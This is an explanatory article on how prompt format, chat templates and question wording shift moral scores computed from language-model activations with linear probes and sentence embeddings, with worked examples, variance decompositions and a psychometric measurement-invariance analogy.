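# How prompt format and chat templates change moral scores read from language model activations

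## What a moral readout is and which parts of a prompt can move it

A moral readout is a number that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and take as a measure of how the model represents the moral standing of a piece of text. They give the model a short description of someone's conduct, take one of its internal vectors before it produces any answer, and reduce that vector to a single score. The score should be high for acceptable conduct and low for unacceptable conduct. The method comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal quantities of neural networks as well as their output. It is appealing because a measurement taken before the answer might capture something that the answer leaves out.

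A model hardly ever receives a moral scenario on its own. The prompt may also contain a question, a list of answer options, or the hidden markers that divide a chat into turns, and all of these can affect the vector along with the scenario. To see how much of a score could come from these other parts, one has to know how the vectors are computed.

### From a prompt to a vector

A large language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its developers first train it only to do this, on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft), a standard textbook, describes this second stage as further training of the same network. A researcher can therefore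 run the same prompt through both versions and compare the results.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains step by step. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors as a weighted sum, with larger weights for more relevant tokens, and a small feedforward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer. The vector at one token after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt yields 640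 activations, any of which a researcher could read.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one ending "because it was too tired" and the other "too wide". The sentences are identical up to the word "it", so their activations are too. The activation at "it" may contain information about both the chicken and the road, but it can't reflect which one "it" refers to, because that depends on a later word. Only activations from "tired" or "wide" onward can reflect the difference.

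Most studies read the score at the last token of the prompt because it is the only token whose activation can draw on everything in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this activation is also the model's state immediately before the first generated token. But the activation can also draw on the prompt's format. A question placed after the scenario leaves the activations at the scenario's words unchanged and affects only later ones, whereas an instruction placed before the scenario can alter the activation at every word of it.

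Some researchers average over all of a text's tokens instead of choosing one. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for instance, does this to get each text's vector for its moral probes. If a question were attached to a text, the question's tokens would enter the average too, and a longer question would have more weight.

### From a vector to a score

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

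score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the intercept. If activations had only three numbers, with h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b = −0.3, the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h grows as the activation lies further along it. The intercept b sets where the score crosses zero. A positive score means the scenario is classified as acceptable.

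The three common ways to find w all start from example texts that the researcher has sorted into two groups. One is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b together so that the probe predicts the labels as well as possible. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) did this for moral scenarios in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, using a function σ to convert the score into a probability (a score of 0.3 becomes about 0.57).

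The difference of class means, w = μ₊ − μ₋, is the average activation of one group minus that of the other, and it needs no training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built their moral directions this way, scaled them to length 1 and used the projection w·h alone as the score. Turning the score into a verdict requires a threshold. A natural choice is halfway between the two projected averages, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses for a truth probe. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, this direction depends only on the two group means, while logistic regression uses every training example and may separate the groups better when the difference between the means doesn't separate them well.

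The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers usually take paired texts, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, centre the differences on their average and compute the component from those, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes. The component has no natural sign, so they need labelled examples to decide which end counts as "good". If every subtraction runs from good to bad, the average difference equals the difference of class means, so centring removes the vector that the difference-of-means method would return. The component then captures the main way in which pairs differ from the average pair. It may well point in a similar direction, but this isn't guaranteed. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses both principal components and logistic regression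 on judgments about privacy, a related kind of norm.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train truth probes without an intercept b. But they first subtract the average training activation μ from every activation, and w·(h − μ) equals w·h + b with b = −w·μ. The probes therefore still have an intercept, and it depends on the format of the training prompts.

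Two measures recur throughout this work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

The term "moral direction" also covers several contrasts. Xu and colleagues separate, among other things, acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Yu and colleagues separate scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, from scenarios about other concerns or mere social norms. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so a theft and a rescue could both score high on such a direction.

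### One scenario in six forms

Most people would mildly disapprove of keeping a wallet found on a train. The table shows this example in six forms that roughly match those researchers use, and marks the last token of each, where they would normally read the score.

| Form | What the model receives | Token at which the score is read |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | Keeping a wallet found on a train. | The full stop |
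| Sentence to complete | Keeping a wallet found on a train is morally | "morally" |
| Yes/no question | Keeping a wallet found on a train. Is this morally acceptable? Answer yes or no. Answer: | The final colon |
| A/B choice | Keeping a wallet found on a train. Is this morally acceptable? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer: ( | The last opening bracket |
| Request for free text | Keeping a wallet found on a train. What do you think of this? | The question mark |
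| Chat template with a system prompt | A system message ("You are a helpful assistant."), a user message with the scenario and the yes/no question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | The last token of that marker |

The conduct is the same in every row, but almost everything else about the reading position differs, including the token itself. Each activation starts as the vector for its own token, such as "morally" or a colon, so two scores can differ before either activation contains any information about wallets. Poulis and colleagues had this problem in their truth study, where the bare statement ends in a full stop and the question version in a colon, so they ran a control with the same final token in both.

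The next word the model has to predict also differs. After "is morally", it is probably an adjective. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) use this form in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, along with a version that ends in "is", to separate the effect of the word "morally" from that of the conduct. After an open bracket, the next token is a letter. If A always stood for the acceptable option, a probe could learn to detect an upcoming "A" and appear to measure moral content. Xu and colleagues put the two scenarios of each utilitarian item in random order to prevent this. Their questions also change with the moral theory under study, from "Is this morally acceptable?" to "Is this scenario just?", so applying a probe trained on one theory to another changes the wording as well as the moral content.

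Users never see the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens. The template turns a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), into that sequence by inserting special tokens where turns begin and end. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, mark the user's turn with different tokens, and the documentation warns that using the wrong ones can make performance drastically worse. Another setting adds the marker that opens the assistant's reply. With the setting off, the last token belongs to the end of the user's message. For some models the setting does nothing, because they have no such marker. "The last token of the templated prompt" can therefore refer to different tokens in two studies that describe their method in the same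 words. Researchers can also leave the template out. Liga and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned models raw text, which makes them comparable with base models but differs from how people normally use chatbots.

The system prompt is text placed before everything the user writes to set the task, role or tone. It may be as bland as the one in the table, or it may carry the whole task. In *OMIT the Action* (2026), the system prompt for a moral dilemma tells the model to reason first, to end with exactly "yes" or "no", and not to refuse or hedge. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) move their instructions to the system message, so that the user's message contains only the dilemma. This changes the position of the instructions more than their wording. Because the system prompt precedes the scenario, it can affect every activation in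 the scenario.

### Scores without an answer key

Researchers can check a truth probe against known facts. Poulis and colleagues train theirs on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", which is true whatever the prompt looks like. If the probe scores that statement as false when a question precedes it, the probe is wrong.

The problem is worse for moral scores. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people disagree about morality in a way that rules out a definitive ground truth, and that evaluators should assess reasonableness and consistency instead. On prompt format, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that there is no correct verdict to measure against, and sensitivity to the prompt therefore cannot be dismissed as error. Both papers are about models' answers, but the argument applies at least as well to activations.

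Moral probes do have labels, which come from people. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate their phrases, and some conduct is bad enough that hardly anyone would contest the rating. But an AUROC computed from such labels measures agreement with the annotators in the format the researcher tested. If the wallet example scores as acceptable in one format and unacceptable in another, the labels are least useful when people disagree about that case.

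Stability is therefore part of the evidence. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) use it to test written responses. If two prompts share the same morally relevant structure, a morally sensitive model should find much the same morally relevant features in both. They set two conditions that any format experiment should also meet. The change must preserve the moral content, and it must be strong enough that it could plausibly have made a difference, since stability under a trivial change proves little. Swapping the letters A and B meets the first condition, but replacing "acceptable" with "just" arguably doesn't. An act can be unkind without being unjust, so a change in the score might correctly reflect the change in meaning.

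Stability doesn't show that a readout is valid either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) treats verdicts that survive a reversed order of options as evidence of consistency only. A probe that responded to violent vocabulary might give the same score for all six forms of a scenario while still measuring vocabulary.

### The score and the spoken answer

The model's answer is a separate quantity from the probe's score, although both are computed from the model's activations. To produce a word, the model takes the activation at the last token after the final layer, converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. The probe's score uses weights that the researcher supplied, often at a middle layer, and the model may not use the direction those weights define. *Steering Vectors for Competing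 Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that being able to decode a moral framework from the activations does not show that the model uses it. A format could therefore change either the answer or the score without changing the other.

The score is useful when formats vary because it is the same kind of number in every format. The probe computes it from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text. Answers differ in form, so to compare free text with fixed choices, van Nuenen and Sachdeva needed another model to sort each free response into one of five verdicts, a step that introduces its own errors. A prompt that tells the model to reason first, like the one in *OMIT the Action*, also puts a long stretch of generated text between the scenario and the "yes" or "no".

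Whether those numbers are comparable depends on how much the format moves the scores and how it moves them. Suppose a probe scores returning the wallet four points above keeping it. A format change that moves scores by half a point is then a minor problem, but one that moves them by ten points is larger than the difference the probe is meant to measure. If the format adds the same amount to every scenario's score, a new value of b corrects the shift, but if it changes the direction that separates good conduct from bad, the old w is measuring something else.

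## Separating a constant shift from a change of direction

A new format may shift every score by a constant, change the direction that separates good conduct from bad, or widen or narrow the gaps between scenarios. The scores alone often fit more than one of these explanations, so it helps to write down how format affects the score.

### How format enters the score

Suppose each scenario i has a moral standing m(i), a single number for how acceptable the language model represents the conduct as being, and suppose this number is the same in every format. The activation for scenario i in format f then has three parts:

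h(i, f) = c(f) + m(i)·v(f) + r(i, f)

The vector c(f) is whatever the format contributes to all scenarios alike, such as the effect of ending in a colon. The vector v(f) is the step that the activation takes, in this format, when the moral standing rises by one unit. The remainder r(i, f) holds everything else, including the scenario's topic and length. Putting this activation into the probe's formula, score = w·h + b, gives

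score(i, f) = [w·c(f) + b] + [w·v(f)]·m(i) + w·r(i, f)

The intercept, w·c(f) + b, is the same for every scenario in the format, and an offset is a change in this intercept. The slope, w·v(f), is the number of points the score rises for each unit of moral standing.

The slope equals the length of w times the length of v(f) times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose v(f) starts out pointing in the same direction as w. The slope halves if v(f) keeps that direction but becomes half as long. It also halves if v(f) keeps its length but turns 60 degrees, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A researcher who keeps w fixed sees the same slope in both cases.

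### Four formats in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the problem. Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first coordinate and a positive score counts as acceptable. The table gives the average activation for unacceptable scenarios and for acceptable ones in each of four invented formats.

| Format | Unacceptable mean | Acceptable mean | Mean scores along w | Distance between the means | Cosine of a refitted direction with w |
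|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Format B raises every score by two points. The ranking and the gap between the groups stay the same, but the average unacceptable scenario now scores 1, so the probe classifies both groups as acceptable. Subtracting the format's mean score of 2 brings the group averages back to −1 and 1.

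Formats C and D give identical mean scores along w, so those scores cannot distinguish the two formats. In both, the gap between the groups' mean scores has fallen from 2 to 1. In C, the groups have moved closer together. In D, they are as far apart as in A, but the line between them has turned by 60 degrees, so only half of the distance lies along w.

Refitting a direction inside each format can tell formats C and D apart. The difference of class means in C is (1, 0), which still points along w. In D it is (1, 1.73), whose cosine with w is 0.5. Scoring D's scenarios along this new direction, scaled to length 1, gives −1 and 1 again. Refitting in C does not improve the scores.

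A lower AUROC doesn't prove that the direction has turned. Suppose individual scenarios are normally distributed around their group's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The AUROC along w is then about 0.998 in A and B and 0.92 in both C and D. Refitting restores 0.998 in D but leaves C at 0.92, because C shrinks the gap between the groups without turning the direction. If C also halved the scatter, its AUROC wouldn't drop, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't rule out a change of scale.

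If the format turns the moral direction by 90 degrees, the old probe w picks up none of the moral difference, and beyond 90 degrees it ranks unacceptable conduct above acceptable conduct. Real formats can also combine these changes, for instance by shifting all activations to one side while turning the direction slightly. A logistic-regression probe may turn even when the difference between the means doesn't change, because its direction also depends on how the scenarios are spread around those means.

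### How much of the variation belongs to the scenario

The two-dimensional example deals with group averages. To measure how much format affects the scores of individual scenarios, researchers can score every scenario in every format and split the variance of the scores into three parts. The scenario part comes from differences between scenarios' averages, the format part comes from differences between formats' averages, and the interaction is the remainder.

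Take four scenarios whose effects are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and three formats whose effects are −2, 0 and 2. Let the interactions be 2, 0 and −2 for scenario 1, the reverse for scenario 2, and zero for the others. Each score is the sum of its three effects:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Scenario 2 | −5 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Scenario 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
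| Scenario 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The scenario variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The format variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67, and the squared interactions average 16/12, or about 1.33. These add up to 9, of which scenarios account for 56%, formats for 30% and interactions for 15% (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding).

Scenario 1 has the lowest average, but scenario 2 scores lower in format 1. Subtracting each format's average would remove the 30% but leave this reversal in place. Scenario 1 scores −3 in every format only because its interactions happen to cancel the format effects. Someone who tested only that scenario would conclude that format makes no difference.

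A change of slope also contributes to the interaction, because stretching the gaps between scores raises high-scoring scenarios and lowers low-scoring ones. The interactions would then correlate with the scenario effects, which they don't do here. Interpreting the interaction therefore requires looking at both its size and its pattern.

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, turns such variances into reliability coefficients. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses two of them for ratings of people, and both also apply to scenarios. The relative coefficient is for uses where only the ranking matters. It is the scenario variance divided by the sum of the scenario and interaction variances, here 5/6.33 = 0.79. The absolute coefficient is for uses where the level of the score matters, as it does with a fixed threshold. It adds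 the format variance to the denominator, which gives 5/9 = 0.56. Averaging each scenario's score over all three formats divides the format and interaction variances by three and raises the coefficients to 0.92 and 0.79.

These figures treat the three formats as the only ones of interest. If the formats are a sample from a larger family, the usual estimator corrects for the small numbers of scenarios and formats, and the split becomes 49%, 28% and 23%. The correction raises the interaction's share the most, so a small study that reports raw variances will tend to overstate the reliability of its ranking.

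According to the depression study, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from random error when each cell has only one score. Running the same prompt again doesn't solve this for activations, because the model computes the same values each time, apart from rounding. Useful repetitions come from slightly rewording the scenario or fitting probes on different training examples. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) adds a further safeguard by simulating studies in which a single planted set of preferences drives all five measuring instruments. The simulations show how much the instruments appear to disagree even when all of them measure the same preferences.

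*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) splits variance this way for probes of evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model represents itself as being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Each pair gave a direction, and each model's score was how well that direction separated a fixed set of 400 items. Across four models of the Qwen2.5 family, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and test items. Noël calculated that unlimited items would raise the relative coefficient from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

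The 0.8% figure doesn't transfer to moral scores. Noël compared models, whereas a moral readout usually compares scenarios, which can range in severity from a late library book to a murder. Four models are also very few, and the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 when Noël repeated the work on other families. The reasoning about remedies still applies. If formats reorder the scenarios, using more formats will make each scenario's rank more reliable, but adding more scenarios won't.

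### The same problem in psychometrics

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. A questionnaire may measure the same trait in two groups of people, or it may work differently in each, and the property they want is called measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took over a definition that Mellenbergh had introduced in 1989. Writing x for the observed score, ξ for the underlying trait and g for the group, it requires

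F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the score. Among people with the same trait value, in other words, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the score. For moral readouts, scenarios take the place of people, formats the place of groups, and moral standing the place of the trait.

Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, express the idea as a regression. Each answer equals an intercept, plus a loading times the trait, plus a residual, which is the same form as the score equation above. The loading is the slope. Psychologists then test for invariance in steps:

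- Configural invariance requires the same number of traits and the same pattern of questions belonging to each.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings.
- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

Meredith argued that fairness needs a further step, strict invariance, in which the residual variances are equal too.

Format B fails only the scalar step, because its intercept has changed. Format C changes the slope, which looks like a metric failure. Format D is closer to a configural failure, although it also looks like a metric failure along w alone. The second coordinate was unrelated to moral standing in format A, but in D it carries more of the difference than the first.

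The steps also show which comparisons are safe. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European survey of human values, explains that equal loadings allow researchers to compare relationships between variables across groups, even though the scale may still differ. With moral scores, equal slopes would let a researcher say that the gap between theft and rescue is as large in a chat template as in bare text. If theft scored lower in the template than in bare text, the researcher would also need equal intercepts to attribute the difference to the conduct. Psychologists have often left the intercepts untested. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied studies in which 99% had tested the loadings and only 12% the intercepts. A probe study that reports only AUROC also leaves the intercepts untested.

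Meredith's theory is only a loose analogy because it concerns people selected into groups, and a person usually belongs to only one group. A researcher studying prompt formats has the advantage of being able to put the same scenario into every format and compare the scores directly. The closest human parallel is a questionnaire given in two forms. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*, for example, tests a tobacco-dependence scale for invariance between screen and paper.

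Factor analysis, the usual method for these tests, also needs several questions per trait, while a probe gives one number per scenario. If the activation's coordinates are used as the questions, which of them have zero loadings depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary. A uniform shrinkage like the one in format C might also pass the metric test, because factor analysis usually lets the spread of the trait differ between groups and would attribute the smaller gap to scenarios that really differ less.

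The most basic difference is that a person is assumed to have the trait before answering a questionnaire, while a language model may have no verdict on a scenario until a prompt supplies a context and a question. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with personality questionnaires given to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. All three models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted, and their answers didn't fall into the five personality factors found in human answers. The general tendency to agree resembles an offset, and the missing factors are a configural failure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the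 trait itself differs between the two groups. For a moral probe that fails in a new format, the second possibility would mean that the model represents morality differently in that format.

### The tests and what each can miss

The simplest check is to centre the scores by format, subtracting each format's average from every score in that format. This removes any constant offset exactly, but it is valid only if every format contains the same scenarios. If the chat-template prompts were mostly about rescues and the bare texts mostly about thefts, centring would remove the moral difference along with the format effect. Centring also requires a batch of scenarios, because a single prompt in an unfamiliar format has no average to subtract. Subtracting the mean activation before scoring has the same effect, provided the mean comes from the format being tested. Poulis and colleagues centre their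 truth probes on the training format, and the threshold of such a probe can stop working in another format.

Even where centring is legitimate, it may not be enough. Meredith tried it on 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, subtracting the average for each person's sex from their scores and then pooling everyone. This improved the fit of a three-factor model. But the groups differed in more than their averages, and the simpler structure that theory predicted still fitted poorly (p = 0.013).

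Cross-format AUROC measures how well a probe fitted in one format ranks the scenarios in another. It directly tests whether the old direction still works, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated data, in a study of whether directions for refusing harmful requests survive quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A pure shift of the scores left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise did change AUROC. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

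A researcher has to compute the AUROC separately for each format. If scenarios from formats A and B are pooled, an acceptable scenario in A and an unacceptable one in B both score about 1, and with the scatter assumed earlier, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.87. The offset between the formats causes this entire drop, but it could be mistaken for a change of direction.

Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones. Applied to formats, this means plotting each scenario's score in format B against its score in format A and fitting a line. The intercept estimates the offset, the slope estimates the change of scale, and the scatter around the line contains the interaction. But formats C and D would both give a slope of 0.5, so the slope doesn't distinguish a change of scale from a change of direction. Random error in the format A scores also flattens the line, so a slope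 somewhat below 1 may reflect only that error.

To tell a constant shift from a change of direction, researchers have to compare directions fitted separately in the two formats. Even within one format, two directions fitted on different samples will differ a little because of sampling error. Researchers can measure this difference by splitting one format's scenarios into two random halves, fitting a direction on each half and taking the cosine between the two directions. This split-half cosine, rather than 1, is the ceiling against which a cross-format cosine should be judged.

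For the difference of class means, Varshney gives an approximate formula:

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class before the split, d is the number of coordinates in the activation, and ρ = δ/σ, where δ is the distance between the true class means and σ is the standard deviation within a class along one coordinate. Both halves contain the same true difference, of length δ, but their errors are independent, so the dot product of the two estimates is δ² on average. Each estimate's own error adds 4dσ²/n to its squared length on average. Dividing δ² by δ² + 4dσ²/n gives the formula.

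In a moral study with 200 scenarios per class, 4,096 coordinates and ρ = 20, κ would be about 19.5 and the ceiling about 0.83. A cosine of 0.83 between two formats, measured on samples of the same size, would therefore be no evidence that the direction had turned. Varshney found a small turn even though the cosine was much higher. Refusal directions from a model and its 4-bit version had a cosine of 0.965, while directions from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980. The difference of 0.015 was more than twice the spread of the split-half values. Varshney says the ceiling must be measured inside the altered model, because compression may make the estimates noisier without turning the direction. For the same reason, a format study should measure the ceiling separately in each format.

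The sample sizes also have to match. Each half contains only half the scenarios, so directions fitted on complete, independent samples agree better than the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this and raises a ceiling of 0.83 to 0.91. If both directions come from the same scenarios, they share part of their sampling error, which can hide a small change of direction. Fitting format A's direction on one half and format B's on the other avoids both problems. One can then estimate the true cosine by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two ceilings, a correction that *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) explains for correlations. With both ceilings at 0.83, an observed cosine of 0.50 becomes 0.60, which reduces the estimated angle from 60 to 53 degrees.

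In Noël's evaluation-awareness probes, the direction turned far more than sampling error can explain. Directions fitted to the same pair of framings on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. But these probes separate one framing from the other, so new framings change the contrast itself as well as its context. A moral probe compares good and bad scenarios within one format, so most of what the format adds cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A format change may therefore turn a moral direction much less.

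A low cosine between the old and new probe directions doesn't prove that the old probe has stopped working. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so two quite different directions can both separate the same scenarios. The cosine is therefore best reported with the cross-format AUROC, though neither measure detects a constant offset.

The remaining test is to choose the threshold, the direction and any correction using a few formats, then apply them unchanged to formats that played no part in the choice. Noël had at first recommended leaving out the first and last layers when scoring a probe, because this seemed to make comparisons between models more reliable. On new framings, with the expected direction of the effect fixed in advance, the estimated change in the coefficient ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the advice. Testing on held-out formats shows whether a repair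 carries over, but not why it fails. Success is evidence only for formats that resemble the ones tested, so a repair that works on a second wording of a yes/no question is weak evidence that it will work on a chat template.

### When the offset is a real judgment

The analysis so far assumes that a scenario's moral standing is the same in every format. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to judge as a strict magistrate would, and every score falls by two points. The words about strictness may have shifted all the activations along w without changing how the model represents any of the acts, or the model may now represent every act as less acceptable.

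Under the measurement model, moving c(f) by some multiple of v(f) produces exactly the same activations as adding that multiple to every m(i), so nothing computed from the activations can distinguish the two. Any movement outside the v(f) direction must have a cause other than a change in m(i), but the part along v(f) remains ambiguous. Meredith found similarly that some kinds of bias in human tests are indistinguishable from natural differences between groups.

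Truth probes can use known facts as fixed points when comparing formats. A moral study could try something similar by assuming, for example, that torturing someone for fun is equally unacceptable in every format. That assumption is plausible when the change is from "(A)" to "(1)", but under the strict magistrate, whether the judgment stays the same is the question being tested. The model's answers might help, since a real change of judgment should probably affect them too, but answers have format effects of their own.

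Centring removes the two-point shift either way. This is harmless if a researcher wants to know whether the model ranks theft below rescue in both formats, but centred scores can't show whether the system prompt made the model more severe.

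## Question templates in moral scores from sentence embeddings, 2019 to 2024

The earliest of these scores also required researchers to choose a question. A group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt computed them from 2019 using sentence encoders, which are models that turn a whole sentence into one vector, called its sentence embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions.

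Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended a conference paper from the year before. They embedded a question such as "Should I murder?" along with a yes answer and a no answer, and computed

score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

The score is positive if the question's embedding lies closer to the yes answer than to the no answer. "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" could lead to different answers for the same action, so the researchers wrote ten questions and averaged the ten scores. The other eight questions began "Should I", "Shall I", "May I" or "Is it allowed to", or asked whether the action was desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary.

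The scores were still offset from zero after averaging over the ten questions. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues scored 50 verbs for things people should do and 50 for things they shouldn't. With Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the dos averaged −0.001 and the don'ts −0.037. The best dividing line was therefore near −0.02, and a threshold at zero would have put the average do among the don'ts. The offset was about half as large as the gap between the groups. Averaging can't remove an offset that all ten questions share. Such an offset would arise if questions generally resembled the no answers slightly more than the yes answers.

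Averaging over questions does not protect against changes in how the action itself is worded, either. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, "harm people" scored −0.058. Putting seven flattering adjectives before "people" raised the score to 0.019, an increase about twice the gap between the average scores for dos and don'ts.

### MoralDirection, step by step

*BERT has a Moral Compass* also introduced a way to score actions without any answers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, developed it into a method called MoralDirection:

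1. Choose 64 verbs, from "smile" and "thank" to "murder" and "torture", with some less clear-cut ones such as "eat" and "travel".
2. Put each verb into the same ten questions, which gives 640 sentences.
3. Embed every sentence with Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT with extra training that makes its sentence embeddings comparable.
4. Average each verb's ten embeddings, which leaves 64 vectors.
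5. Compute the first principal component of those vectors and use it as the moral axis, m.
6. Score any new phrase by projecting its embedding u onto the axis, u·m, and divide by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

To test the axis, the researchers asked people yes/no questions about 117 actions, some with context ("kill time", "kill people"). Scores on the axis correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The second and third components had correlations close to zero.

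A correlation ignores any constant offset and any uniform change of scale, so these figures are little help in deciding where zero should lie. Eating meat scored −0.6, although the Darmstadt volunteers were evenly split and most online participants approved. The zero point mattered when the group used the scores to filter text written by GPT-2, an early generative model, with fixed thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. For prompts that already tended towards toxicity, the threshold of 0 cut the probability of toxic output from 0.71 to 0.31. But the group derived the axis from short questions and applied it to running text, so a score of 0 may not mean the same thing in both.

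With Sentence-BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance between the verbs. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86%, and Schramowski and colleagues concluded that this encoder had no clear single moral axis. The results also depended on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues put three random sets of common English verbs into the same ten questions, again with Sentence-BERT, the first component explained only about 15% of the variance, and its correlations with the human ratings were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The moral questions alone therefore don't guarantee a moral axis. When they instead replaced their original verbs with other clear dos and don'ts, the new axis agreed closely with the old one (r = 0.92).

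They also scored the 117 actions in three forms: as the questions that participants had answered, as averages over the ten questions, and as bare phrases. The correlation with human ratings was about the same for all three, and slightly higher for the averages and the bare phrases. An axis fitted on questions could therefore order bare phrases about as well as questions. This is encouraging evidence about the axis, but a correlation computed within each form can't show whether one form gets consistently higher scores than another.

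### What averaging removes and what it hides

The embedding of verb i in question q can be written as

e(i, q) = a(q) + s(i) + t(i, q)

Here a(q) is what the question adds to every verb, s(i) is what the verb contributes in every question, and t(i, q) is the interaction between them. Averaging over the ten questions gives every verb the same question term, the mean of the ten a(q). Principal component analysis (PCA) removes this term when it subtracts the mean over all verbs. If the researchers had pooled all 640 embeddings instead, differences between questions would have counted as variance, and the first component might have separated "Shall I" questions from "Is it polite to" questions.

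Averaging over ten questions helps by reducing the interaction. If the interaction varies independently from question to question, averaging cuts its variance to a tenth. Ten questions have no advantage in handling the offset, since a single question would also have had only one to subtract.

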